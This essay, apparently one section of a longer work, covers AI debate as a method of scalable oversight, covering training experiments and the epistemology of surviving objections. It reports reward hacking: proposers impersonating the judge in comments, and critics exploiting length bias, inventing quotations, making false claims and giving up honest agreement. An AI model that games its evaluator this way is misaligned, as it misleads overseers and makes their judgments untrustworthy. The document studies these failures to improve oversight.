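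Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the model playing both proposer and critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The proposer was slightly less accurate than the judge at first but soon overtook it.

The judge voted eight times on each answer. If six votes went to the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

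When the proposer trained without a critic, the judge approved more and more of its answers, while the judge's accuracy peaked and then declined. The proposer had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60% of the way through. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

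With a critic, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer, and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the proposer for matching the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The 45% figure is imprecise, and it seems large partly because the gap was small. The researchers did only one training run with the correct answers. If that run had peaked one point lower, the same 2.1-point improvement would have recovered 57% of the gap, and if it had peaked one point higher, 37%. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate peaked higher than training without a critic, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

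Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they may continue training long after the model has started to get worse. However, debate took more training to reach its peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable, and only half of each batch of debates trained the proposer.

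### Critics that hack the judge

Critics can exploit a judge's errors too. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, which didn't limit critique length, critics wrote more and more and soon won almost every exchange because the judge was biased toward longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

They solved the problem by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit, set at 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. At the 150-word limit, critics became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Length gave models a similar advantage over human debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

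A proposer learns nothing from a critic that defeats every answer, right or wrong. If a critic defeats a share c of wrong answers (its catch rate) and a share f of right ones (its false-alarm rate), the proposer wins with probability 1 − c when wrong and 1 − f when right, so a right answer improves its chance of winning by c − f. To take invented figures, a good critic might defeat 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, which gives right answers an advantage of 70 percentage points. If a long-winded critic defeats 98% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones, the advantage is only 2 points.

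This also explains how a proposer can improve while its judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which critics learned to win with spurious objections but proposers still became more accurate. For example, the catch rate might rise from 80% to 90% while the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 60%. If most answers are right, the judge becomes much less accurate, but it still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, by 30 percentage points.

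The two experiments seem to give different answers about whether debate reduces judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of the problems. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of the problems it was given, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words). When most answers are right, a critic has few real flaws to find and may learn to invent some. The results may also differ less than they seem to, because Kenton and colleagues' critics hacked the judge too until the researchers limited the length of their critiques.

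Even with the limits, the critics did not stay honest. Early in training they often admitted that an answer was right, but by the end they rarely did. Critics instructed to confirm correct solutions ended up behaving just like those told to make the strongest case against the answer, because objecting earned more reward. The critics found steps that the proposer had skipped, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The judge could therefore learn little from the mere fact that a critic objected, unlike in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, where critics were free to agree.

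Rewards overrode instructions in the other direction too. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, it obeyed at first but soon learned in training to solve the problems, because right answers won more often. They describe this as a mild test, since a model that had learned in training to mislead people might be harder to correct.

### Bluffs, rebuttals and stubborn judges

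Critics became less honest when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. Critics then invented quotations from the proposer's answer or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed.

Letting the proposer reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as when it trained with a critic and the normal judge. With the normal judge, replies brought no advantage, and they didn't help Elasky and colleagues' judges either. A reply may matter most when the objection could be a bluff and the judge can't check it alone. But besides correcting critics, the proposers also answered them with capital letters and accusations.

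Critics can also fail to persuade a judge when they are right. Kenton and colleagues trained some critics using the correct answers. Critics rewarded for classifying answers correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but those rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too hard to change or too erratic for the critics to learn from. A model can learn to recognise errors and still have trouble convincing a judge of them, which Elasky and colleagues' five pairs could not show.

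### Does the critic need training?

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer worked no better than no critic, though they give no figures. By contrast, in Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, by Gould and colleagues (2026), adding a critic generally made the selected answers more accurate, but making the critic more effective at winning added little.

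Gould and colleagues chose 28 questions about code, logic puzzles and formal proofs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong. For each question, they had it write 50 answers and 50 objections to each answer. A weaker model, acting as judge, then estimated the probability that each answer was right after reading each objection. Rather than train the models, the researchers imitated training the proposer by selecting the answer the judge rated highest out of several, and imitated training the critic by selecting the objection that lowered the judge's estimate most.

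When Gould and colleagues selected coding answers by the judge's estimate alone, stronger selection made the chosen answers more convincing but less accurate. Including objections reduced this problem. On the logic puzzles, selection improved accuracy even without a critic. Choosing the most damaging of ten objections instead of a typical one made no detectable difference to accuracy overall. Gould and colleagues say this doesn't settle whether training the critic helps, because their method can't detect small improvements.

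A stronger critic might not change which answer wins, as an invented example shows. Suppose three objections to a right answer leave the judge 80%, 70% and 60% sure of it, and three objections to a wrong answer leave the judge 60%, 40% and 20% sure of it. The right answer wins whether we average the three figures or use only the lowest. But suppose instead that the judge is 55% sure of the right answer after each objection, and 90%, 90% and 0% sure of the wrong one, because only the third objection to it contains a counterexample. The average then favours the wrong answer by 60% to 55%, while the lowest figure favours the right answer by 55% to 0%.

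The researchers saw something similar on five of ten coding questions, where stronger critics were better at finding counterexamples. On another question, even the strongest critics couldn't find one, and favouring the most damaging objections made the results worse. According to a follow-up comment on the post, most of the critic's benefit came from averaging over several objections, and favouring the most damaging ones added little except on code with a rebuttal.

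An objection can persuade a judge even if it is partly wrong. One program used a formula for the average number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every point on a tree. For a tree made up of a centre and two neighbours, the formula gives 6. A weak critic did the calculation and wrongly agreed with the formula, which left the judge 59% confident that the program was correct. A stronger critic said the answer should be 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The correct answer is 5, because a walk from the centre takes one step to reach a neighbour, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other neighbour. The stronger critic was right to reject the formula, but it had miscalculated too. The judge had to answer with a single word, so it couldn't write out the arithmetic to check it.

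The conflict with Kenton and colleagues may come from the difference between selecting answers and training a model. Selection can only find tricks that the model already uses occasionally, and Gould and colleagues treated each question separately. During training, a trick that works on one question can spread to all the others. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from question to question, while mathematical skills are more specific. They found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. A proposer might therefore learn tricks that a fixed critic can't expose. If so, training the critic becomes useful only after the proposer has started to surpass it, which Gould and colleagues also consider possible.

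### Working toward a point the judge can check

Debate rewards models for disagreeing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried having them work together instead. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux of their disagreement, such as a disputed assumption or step. In each round, they discuss it, and each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. If they still disagree after five rounds, the judge chooses between their answers.

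Suppose two models disagree about whether the faulty sorting program works. Their debate might narrow the disagreement to how the program handles repeated numbers. The judge could then test it on the list 3, 1, 3 without understanding the rest of the code.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of two stronger models had answered correctly. They used two pairs of these models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were much weaker and, without help, were right less than 20% of the time on average.

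| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two models advising the judge independently | 57.0% |
| Collaborative disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better model in each pair | 64.6% |

Collaboration did better than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. One of the two models was always right, so choosing between their answers at random would have been correct half the time. The debates therefore gave these judges almost no help in choosing between the two answers. Always trusting the better model would have been more accurate on average than collaboration, but developers wouldn't necessarily know which model was better.

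The judges rarely had a disagreement to settle. Both pairs of models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and in the cases that Jiang and colleagues tallied, the judge adopted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. The judge's choice could therefore affect accuracy almost only when the models still disagreed. If that happened in 4% of cases, replacing a judge that guesses between two answers with a perfect one would raise overall accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The results mostly measure how well the stronger models resolved disagreements between themselves, not how well a weak judge could supervise them.

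The models sometimes agreed even though the better argument had not won. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its moves, and about two in five of those changes were from the right answer to the wrong one. On the hardest set of questions, judges chose the right answer about 38% of the time after GPT-4o and Claude collaborated, compared with 57% when the two models advised them independently. Debate also did about 3 points better than collaboration when the two models had stronger judges, which may be better at using the arguments on both sides.

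Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly looking for the right answer. A dishonest model could use the discussion to persuade an honest one to give up the right answer, and a judge that accepts nearly every agreement would probably accept the resulting agreement too.

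## When does surviving a model's objections justify a claim?

Most people who rely on an answer that has gone through a debate will never read the debate. They will know only that a critic attacked the answer and failed. To conclude from this that the answer is right, they have to reason roughly as follows:

1. If the answer were wrong, a sound objection to it would exist.
2. The critic would find that objection.
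3. The critic would voice it.
4. The judge would recognise it as sound.
5. No objection succeeded.
6. The answer is therefore probably right.

### Where the premises fail

Suppose a model predicts that a particular radioactive atom will decay within the hour, but it doesn't. If decay is truly random, nobody could have explained beforehand why this atom would outlast others of its kind. A critic would therefore have had no sound objection to the prediction, even though it was wrong.

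*Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, an online book written around 2023 by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, examines whether every false claim has a sound objection. It describes an attempt to build a machine that finds truth through debate, and it treats a claim as true if and only if there is no coherent challenge to it. The first half of this condition, that true claims have no coherent challenge, is close to a definition, because an undefeated challenge to a claim is a reason why the claim isn't true. The other half implies that every false claim has a coherent challenge. When a claim is false, its negation is true, and a challenge to the claim is a reason to accept the negation. Every truth must then have a sufficient reason, which is Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason.

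To defend the principle, Bricman and colleagues repeat the philosopher Michael Della Rocca's argument that anyone who thinks some facts have reasons and others don't should be able to explain where the line falls, and that nobody has managed to. Counterexamples are also hard to produce, since showing that a claim is false usually involves giving a reason against it. But Bricman and colleagues list free choices, random events and unprovable mathematical claims as possible exceptions, and admit that they haven't proved the principle. People who oversee AI need only a much weaker claim, that most wrong answers of the kind they are checking have objections somebody could state now. This is more plausible for computer code than for forecasts.

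A critic may miss a sound objection because it shares the mistaken assumption behind the claim. Two debaters asked why water contracts when it freezes could argue at length about the cause without either noticing that water expands. Bricman and colleagues point out that every debate needs some common ground, since people can't disagree about a character's name in *Crime and Punishment* unless they agree that the novel exists. Two copies of a model have far more in common than that, including their blind spots. A critic may also know that an answer is wrong but be unable to find the flaw, as in an obfuscated argument.

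A critic may find an objection and not raise it. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, everyone can see that the emperor has no clothes, but the adults go along with the fiction. Bricman and colleagues borrow this example from the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò to show that a whole discussion can rest on an assumption that no participant believes. Models don't face the same social pressure, but Saunders and colleagues' measurements suggested that they sometimes leave out flaws they can detect.

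The judge may also fail to recognise a sound objection. Suppose one debater says it will be dry in London today because the BBC forecast sunshine, and the other says it will be wet because CNN forecast rain. Nothing in the exchange settles which argument is better, so the judge has to decide which forecaster to trust. If the judge chooses the wrong one, the sound objection fails.

Finally, an accurate report that no objection succeeded can still be misleading. Suppose a critic catches 70% of wrong answers each time it runs, and the runs are independent. If a developer runs it ten times on a wrong answer, the answer has a 97% chance of surviving at least one run. Reporting only that run would give users almost no evidence about whether the answer is correct.

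### The value of surviving

If each of the first four premises holds 90% of the time when the ones before it hold, the critic defeats a wrong answer with a sound objection only 66% of the time. Its catch rate may be a little higher, because an unsound objection can also defeat a wrong answer.

Let p be the probability that an answer is right before the critic examines it, d the critic's catch rate and f its false-alarm rate. A share p(1 − f) of all answers are right and survive, and a share (1 − p)(1 − d) are wrong and survive. The probability that a surviving answer is right is therefore:

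p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

Suppose 600 out of 1,000 answers are right, so p = 0.6, and each critic has a false-alarm rate of 0.1.

| Critics | Right answers that survive | Wrong answers that survive | Probability that a survivor is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with d = 0.2 | 540 | 320 | 0.63 |
| One with d = 0.7 | 540 | 120 | 0.82 |
| Two independent critics with d = 0.7 | 486 | 36 | 0.93 |
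| One with d = 0.7 and a duplicate of it | 540 | 120 | 0.82 |

Surviving the weak critic barely raises an answer's probability of being right above the initial 60%. Adding a second, independent critic helps a lot, but it also rejects another 54 right answers. A duplicate critic adds nothing, and most real pairs would fall somewhere between these two cases. If the second critic caught only 20% of the wrong answers that the first had missed, and its false alarms were still independent, the probability would rise from 0.82 to about 0.84. Developers choosing a second critic should therefore care less about its overall catch rate than about how many of the first critic's misses it catches.

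The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. Surviving multiplies the odds by (1 − f)/(1 − d). For a critic with d = 0.7 and f = 0.1, this factor is 3. If d and f are equal, the factor is 1, so surviving doesn't change the odds.

The last step of the argument can fail even when the critic is good. If only 10% of answers are right to begin with, an answer that survives a critic with d = 0.7 has a 25% chance of being right. Accuracy could easily be that low on very hard questions, where people most want a critic's help.

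Surviving a harsh critic can be useful evidence that an answer is right. The long-winded critic in the earlier example, which defeated 98% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones, would be nearly useless for training, but surviving it doubles the odds that an answer is right. With p = 0.6, a survivor has a 75% chance of being right, although only 32 out of 1,000 answers would survive. The estimate is also fragile. If the critic really defeated 98% of right answers too, surviving would be no evidence at all, and it would take many test cases to tell 96% from 98%.

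To measure d and f, developers have to test the critic on answers they already know to be right or wrong. The rates may not carry over to other answers. A critic might catch 90% of the errors in short programs, 60% of those in all programs, and 5% of those in programs by a model trained against it. Someone checking a short program by such a model has to decide which figure applies.

### Answering the right objectors

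The formula treats a claim's survival of objections as evidence that the claim is true. Some philosophers go further and hold that being justified in a belief means being able to answer people who object to it.

Annis (1978), in *A Contextualist Theory of Epistemic Justification*, complained that philosophers had neglected the social side of justification. His example is Jones, who has no medical training and believes that a virus causes polio. If Jones remembers a newspaper reporting that Salk, who developed a polio vaccine, said so, that is good enough, but we would expect a lot more in an examination for a medical degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Contextualism*, Annis thought that a person is justified only if she can answer certain objections that express real doubts, and that it matters who has those doubts. In the medical examination, the objector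 has to hold the appropriate institutional role.

A model could generate the same questions an examiner would ask a medical student. Whether this would make it one of the relevant objectors depends on what objectors need. If they need only knowledge, a model with enough medical knowledge would qualify. If they need an official role, someone would have to give the model one, as a medical school might by letting it conduct examinations. If they need real doubts, a model instructed to object to everything would seem to fail, much as it would fail Mill's demand for sincere opponents.

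A model that isn't a relevant objector could still report what the relevant objectors would say. An accurate report would tell a student which of her examiners' doubts she had to answer. But the models that Pohl and colleagues tested were bad at predicting which arguments people would find convincing. A student who satisfied such a model might have overlooked her examiners' doubts and answered others that none of them had. On Annis's view, satisfying the model would not by itself make her justified.

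Annis's view also lets Jones ignore objections that don't express a real doubt. This matters because a model can always generate another objection, for example that the newspaper misquoted Salk, that Jones misremembers the article, or that the whole story was a hoax. If he had to answer every one, he could never be justified in believing anything.

It is hard to say who the relevant objectors are without making justification too easy. If a company could choose them, it could justify any claim by appointing a lenient critic. Contextualism may also be hard to extend from people's beliefs to arguments. *Epistemic Contextualism and the Context of an Argument* (2005) considered whether contextualist theories of knowledge could explain why an argument justifies its conclusion more strongly in some contexts than in others, and concluded that the prospects were "not promising".

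The philosopher Nicholas Rescher describes scientific debate in *Dialectics*, which Bricman and colleagues quote. When a scientist proposes a significant thesis, self-appointed critics probe it for weak points, while a larger group of uncommitted scientists in effect decides the dispute. Debate between models has similar roles but is less open, because the developer appoints the critic and decides when it has to stop, whereas scientists can return with a new objection ten years later.

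Bricman and colleagues describe pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument developed by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, as holding that an argument is valid if and only if an opponent in a structured dialogue has no strategy that would undermine it. This standard doesn't depend on any particular objector, so when a model's objections fail, we learn only that the strategies it tried didn't work. An exhaustive search could show whether the argument is valid, and logicians can sometimes carry one out. A claim about two light switches has only four cases to check, but nobody can list everything a critic might say about the safety of a bridge.

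### Evidence and reliability

On rival views, justification doesn't depend on objectors. Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. Reliabilists hold that it is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs.

Suppose a shy witness saw a red car clearly in daylight but contradicts herself under cross-examination. She can't answer the lawyer's objections, so Annis's view seems to imply that she isn't justified in believing the car was red. Evidentialists and reliabilists can say she is, because she saw it clearly and eyesight is reliable in good light. Conversely, an astrologer who out-argues every critic hasn't justified a horoscope if horoscopes are no more accurate than guesses.

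These cases show that winning an argument differs from having a well-founded belief. But a defender of Annis could reply that the witness may be entitled to her own belief without having given the jury enough reason to share it. People who get an answer from a model are in the jury's position, so they have more reason than the witness to care how well the answer withstands questioning.

Evidentialists and reliabilists can disagree about whether a person is justified in accepting an answer when she knows that it survived a critic but knows nothing about that critic. If the critic catches 95% of wrong answers and rarely rejects right ones, reliabilists can say that she is justified. Evidentialists would object that she has no evidence that the critic is reliable. The evidentialist standard is safer for overseeing AI, because a person who doesn't know how reliable a critic is would trust a useless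 one just as readily.

Bricman and colleagues explain why that evidence is hard to get. If people compare a machine's answers with what they already know, they learn only that it is truthful on questions they can check. The alternative is to understand its method well enough to trust it, but developers often don't know what methods their models have learned. The book suggests that a very simple method of challenging claims might solve this problem, because people could understand the method and still learn from its results when a machine runs it much faster than they could.

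### Measuring how hard a position is to defeat

Survival depends on how strong the attack was, so Bricman and colleagues propose measuring how much attack a position can withstand. They call this bounded defensibility. Two simulated parties debate, and each has a certain amount of power, defined as its computing resources multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. The defensibility of position A is:

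δ(A) = the smallest d for which a challenger with d times the defender's power can defeat a party that holds A

The challenger may adopt any position. A defensibility of 10 means the challenger needs at least ten times the defender's power to win, and a defensibility of 0.1 means a tenth is enough. Because luck can decide a single debate, the parties debate many times, and the challenger wins only if its scores are higher than the defender's by a statistically significant margin.

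To score the debates without human judges, Bricman and colleagues designed ArgRank. For every pair of statements in a debate, a language model estimates how far one supports or contradicts the other, on a scale from 0 for a strong attack to 1 for strong support. ArgRank then applies PageRank, which Google originally used to rank web pages higher if other highly ranked pages linked to them. ArgRank rates a statement highly if other highly rated statements support it. Each party's score is the average rating of its statements.

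In ArgRank, a statement passes less of its own rating to the statements it attacks, but the attack subtracts nothing from their ratings. If a statement attacks a second one with a weight of 0.1 and is neutral toward a third with a weight of 0.5, it passes five times as much of its rating to the third. An attack has little effect if the attacking statement is itself under heavy attack. ArgRank therefore rewards parties whose statements fit together, and is meant to make contradicting everything a losing strategy.

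Bricman and colleagues then trained a language model, DebateGPT, to earn high ArgRank scores. It wrote the statements for every party in a debate, and training reinforced the ones that helped a party score well. The researchers expected it to argue like a lawyer, as well as possible for whichever party it represented. Since the same model argued every side, they hoped its bias toward each would cancel out.

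The researchers' own tests give little reason to trust the scores. They first checked whether the models that rate support could tell valid reasoning from a common fallacy. From "if the dog detects an intruder, the dog barks" and "the dog does not bark", it follows that the dog hasn't detected an intruder. But if the dog hasn't detected an intruder, it may still be barking at something else, so it doesn't follow that the dog isn't barking. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the smallest model scored about 0.7 and the largest 0.48. When the researchers recombined the same phrases into less plausible sentences, such as "if the dog detects an intruder, the dog does not bark", all the models did about as well as guessing. The models seem to have responded to how dogs normally behave instead of to the logic.

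In a test on 35 debates written with ChatGPT's help, ArgRank agreed with the majority verdict of three team members 54% of the time, which is close to chance for two-sided debates. An older method agreed 80% of the time, but a person first had to translate the arguments into a formal language and decide which considerations took priority, and so had already done much of the judging.

After training, DebateGPT beat its original version in 59% of 64 debates. A model that hadn't improved would do at least that well about one time in twelve. If ArgRank chose the winners, as it did in training, even a real improvement might mean only that DebateGPT had become better at satisfying ArgRank. None of the benchmarks measured how defensible a position was.

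The models are now old, and newer ones would probably be much better at judging whether one statement supports another. But a claim that is hard to refute may still be false. Suppose someone claims that a sorting program always works, but it fails on lists containing one particular large number. The defender only has to ask for a failing list, while the challenger may need millions of tests to find one, so the false claim would have high defensibility.

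A defensibility rating would become evidence only after someone checked how often positions with that rating were true. If 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones were rated at least 10, a rating of 10 or more would triple the odds that an answer was right, as much as surviving the critic with d = 0.7 and f = 0.1 does.

The book's philosophical chapter concedes that even perfect engineering and unlimited computing power would not produce a machine that gives people certain knowledge. Some debates might never end, and debaters without access to the real world could invent a consistent imaginary one to support a false position. A judge who looked only for coherence would not notice. Bricman and colleagues expect a working version to contribute ideas to human debates rather than settle them.

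### Objections from the people affected

Everything so far assumes there is a right answer for the critic to test. Many decisions also involve values, and an objection to such a decision may matter because of who makes it.

Suppose a surgeon recommends a risky operation and answers every medical objection a model can find. The patient then refuses the operation. Her refusal doesn't make the surgeon's estimate of the risks any less likely to be right, but the surgeon can't go ahead, because the decision is hers. Her objection carries standing, meaning that the decision's effect on her gives her a right to be heard and, in this case, to refuse.

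A person may have standing to object to a plan without having the power to veto it. Suppose a council's plan for a bridge requires demolishing a woman's house. A model could tell the council that she will lose her home, and the council could reply that it will pay her the market price. The model might accept this reply, but it can't accept it on her behalf. If she says that no payment would replace the house where she raised her children, the council still has to address her objection.

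Who raises an objection may matter as well as its content. The case for considering content alone is most convincing if the council's only task is to compare benefits and harms, because a model that described the owner's losses as accurately as she could would give the council everything relevant to weighing them. But that view doesn't explain why the patient can refuse an operation that would clearly benefit her, or why people who lose a vote may accept the result more readily if they had a chance to speak.

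People can also let others speak for them, as clients do with lawyers. An owner could give a model standing by authorising it to present her case, and could withdraw that permission if it argued badly. Without her permission, the model could only predict what she would say. Some of those affected, such as animals and people not yet born, can't authorise anyone. A human advocate for them has no more permission than a model does, so the choice between the two depends mainly on which represents their interests better.

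Bricman and colleagues propose applying defensibility to value questions too. One version starts from the values of present-day people and searches for additions that make those values harder to defeat. Another searches for the most defensible ethical position without starting from human values, and a powerful AI could then use that position to guide its actions. They are uneasy about this and ask what should happen if the most defensible position turned out to be hostile to humanity, but they leave the question to the reader.

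Another problem with their proposal is that, on questions of value, people can't measure how often a critic catches wrong answers until they agree which answers are wrong. The people who disagree about the bridge would also disagree about which objections to it had succeeded. Even if they agreed, defeating every argument would not give a position the consent of the people who had to live with it.

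Bricman and colleagues point out that when people debate what to do, doing nothing is not a neutral option, so the side that opposes action can benefit from distraction and delay. A critic that keeps objecting to the bridge has in effect argued successfully for not building it. If the council requires every proposal to survive such a critic but doesn't test doing nothing in the same way, it will favour whoever benefits from the current situation.

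Many disputes mix facts and values, and a council can often separate them. Whether the bridge will shade the gardens beside it is a factual question, so the council can use the survival formula if it knows how often the critic catches errors in such predictions. But the council should ask the gardens' owners whether a shorter journey is worth the shade, because that depends on values.
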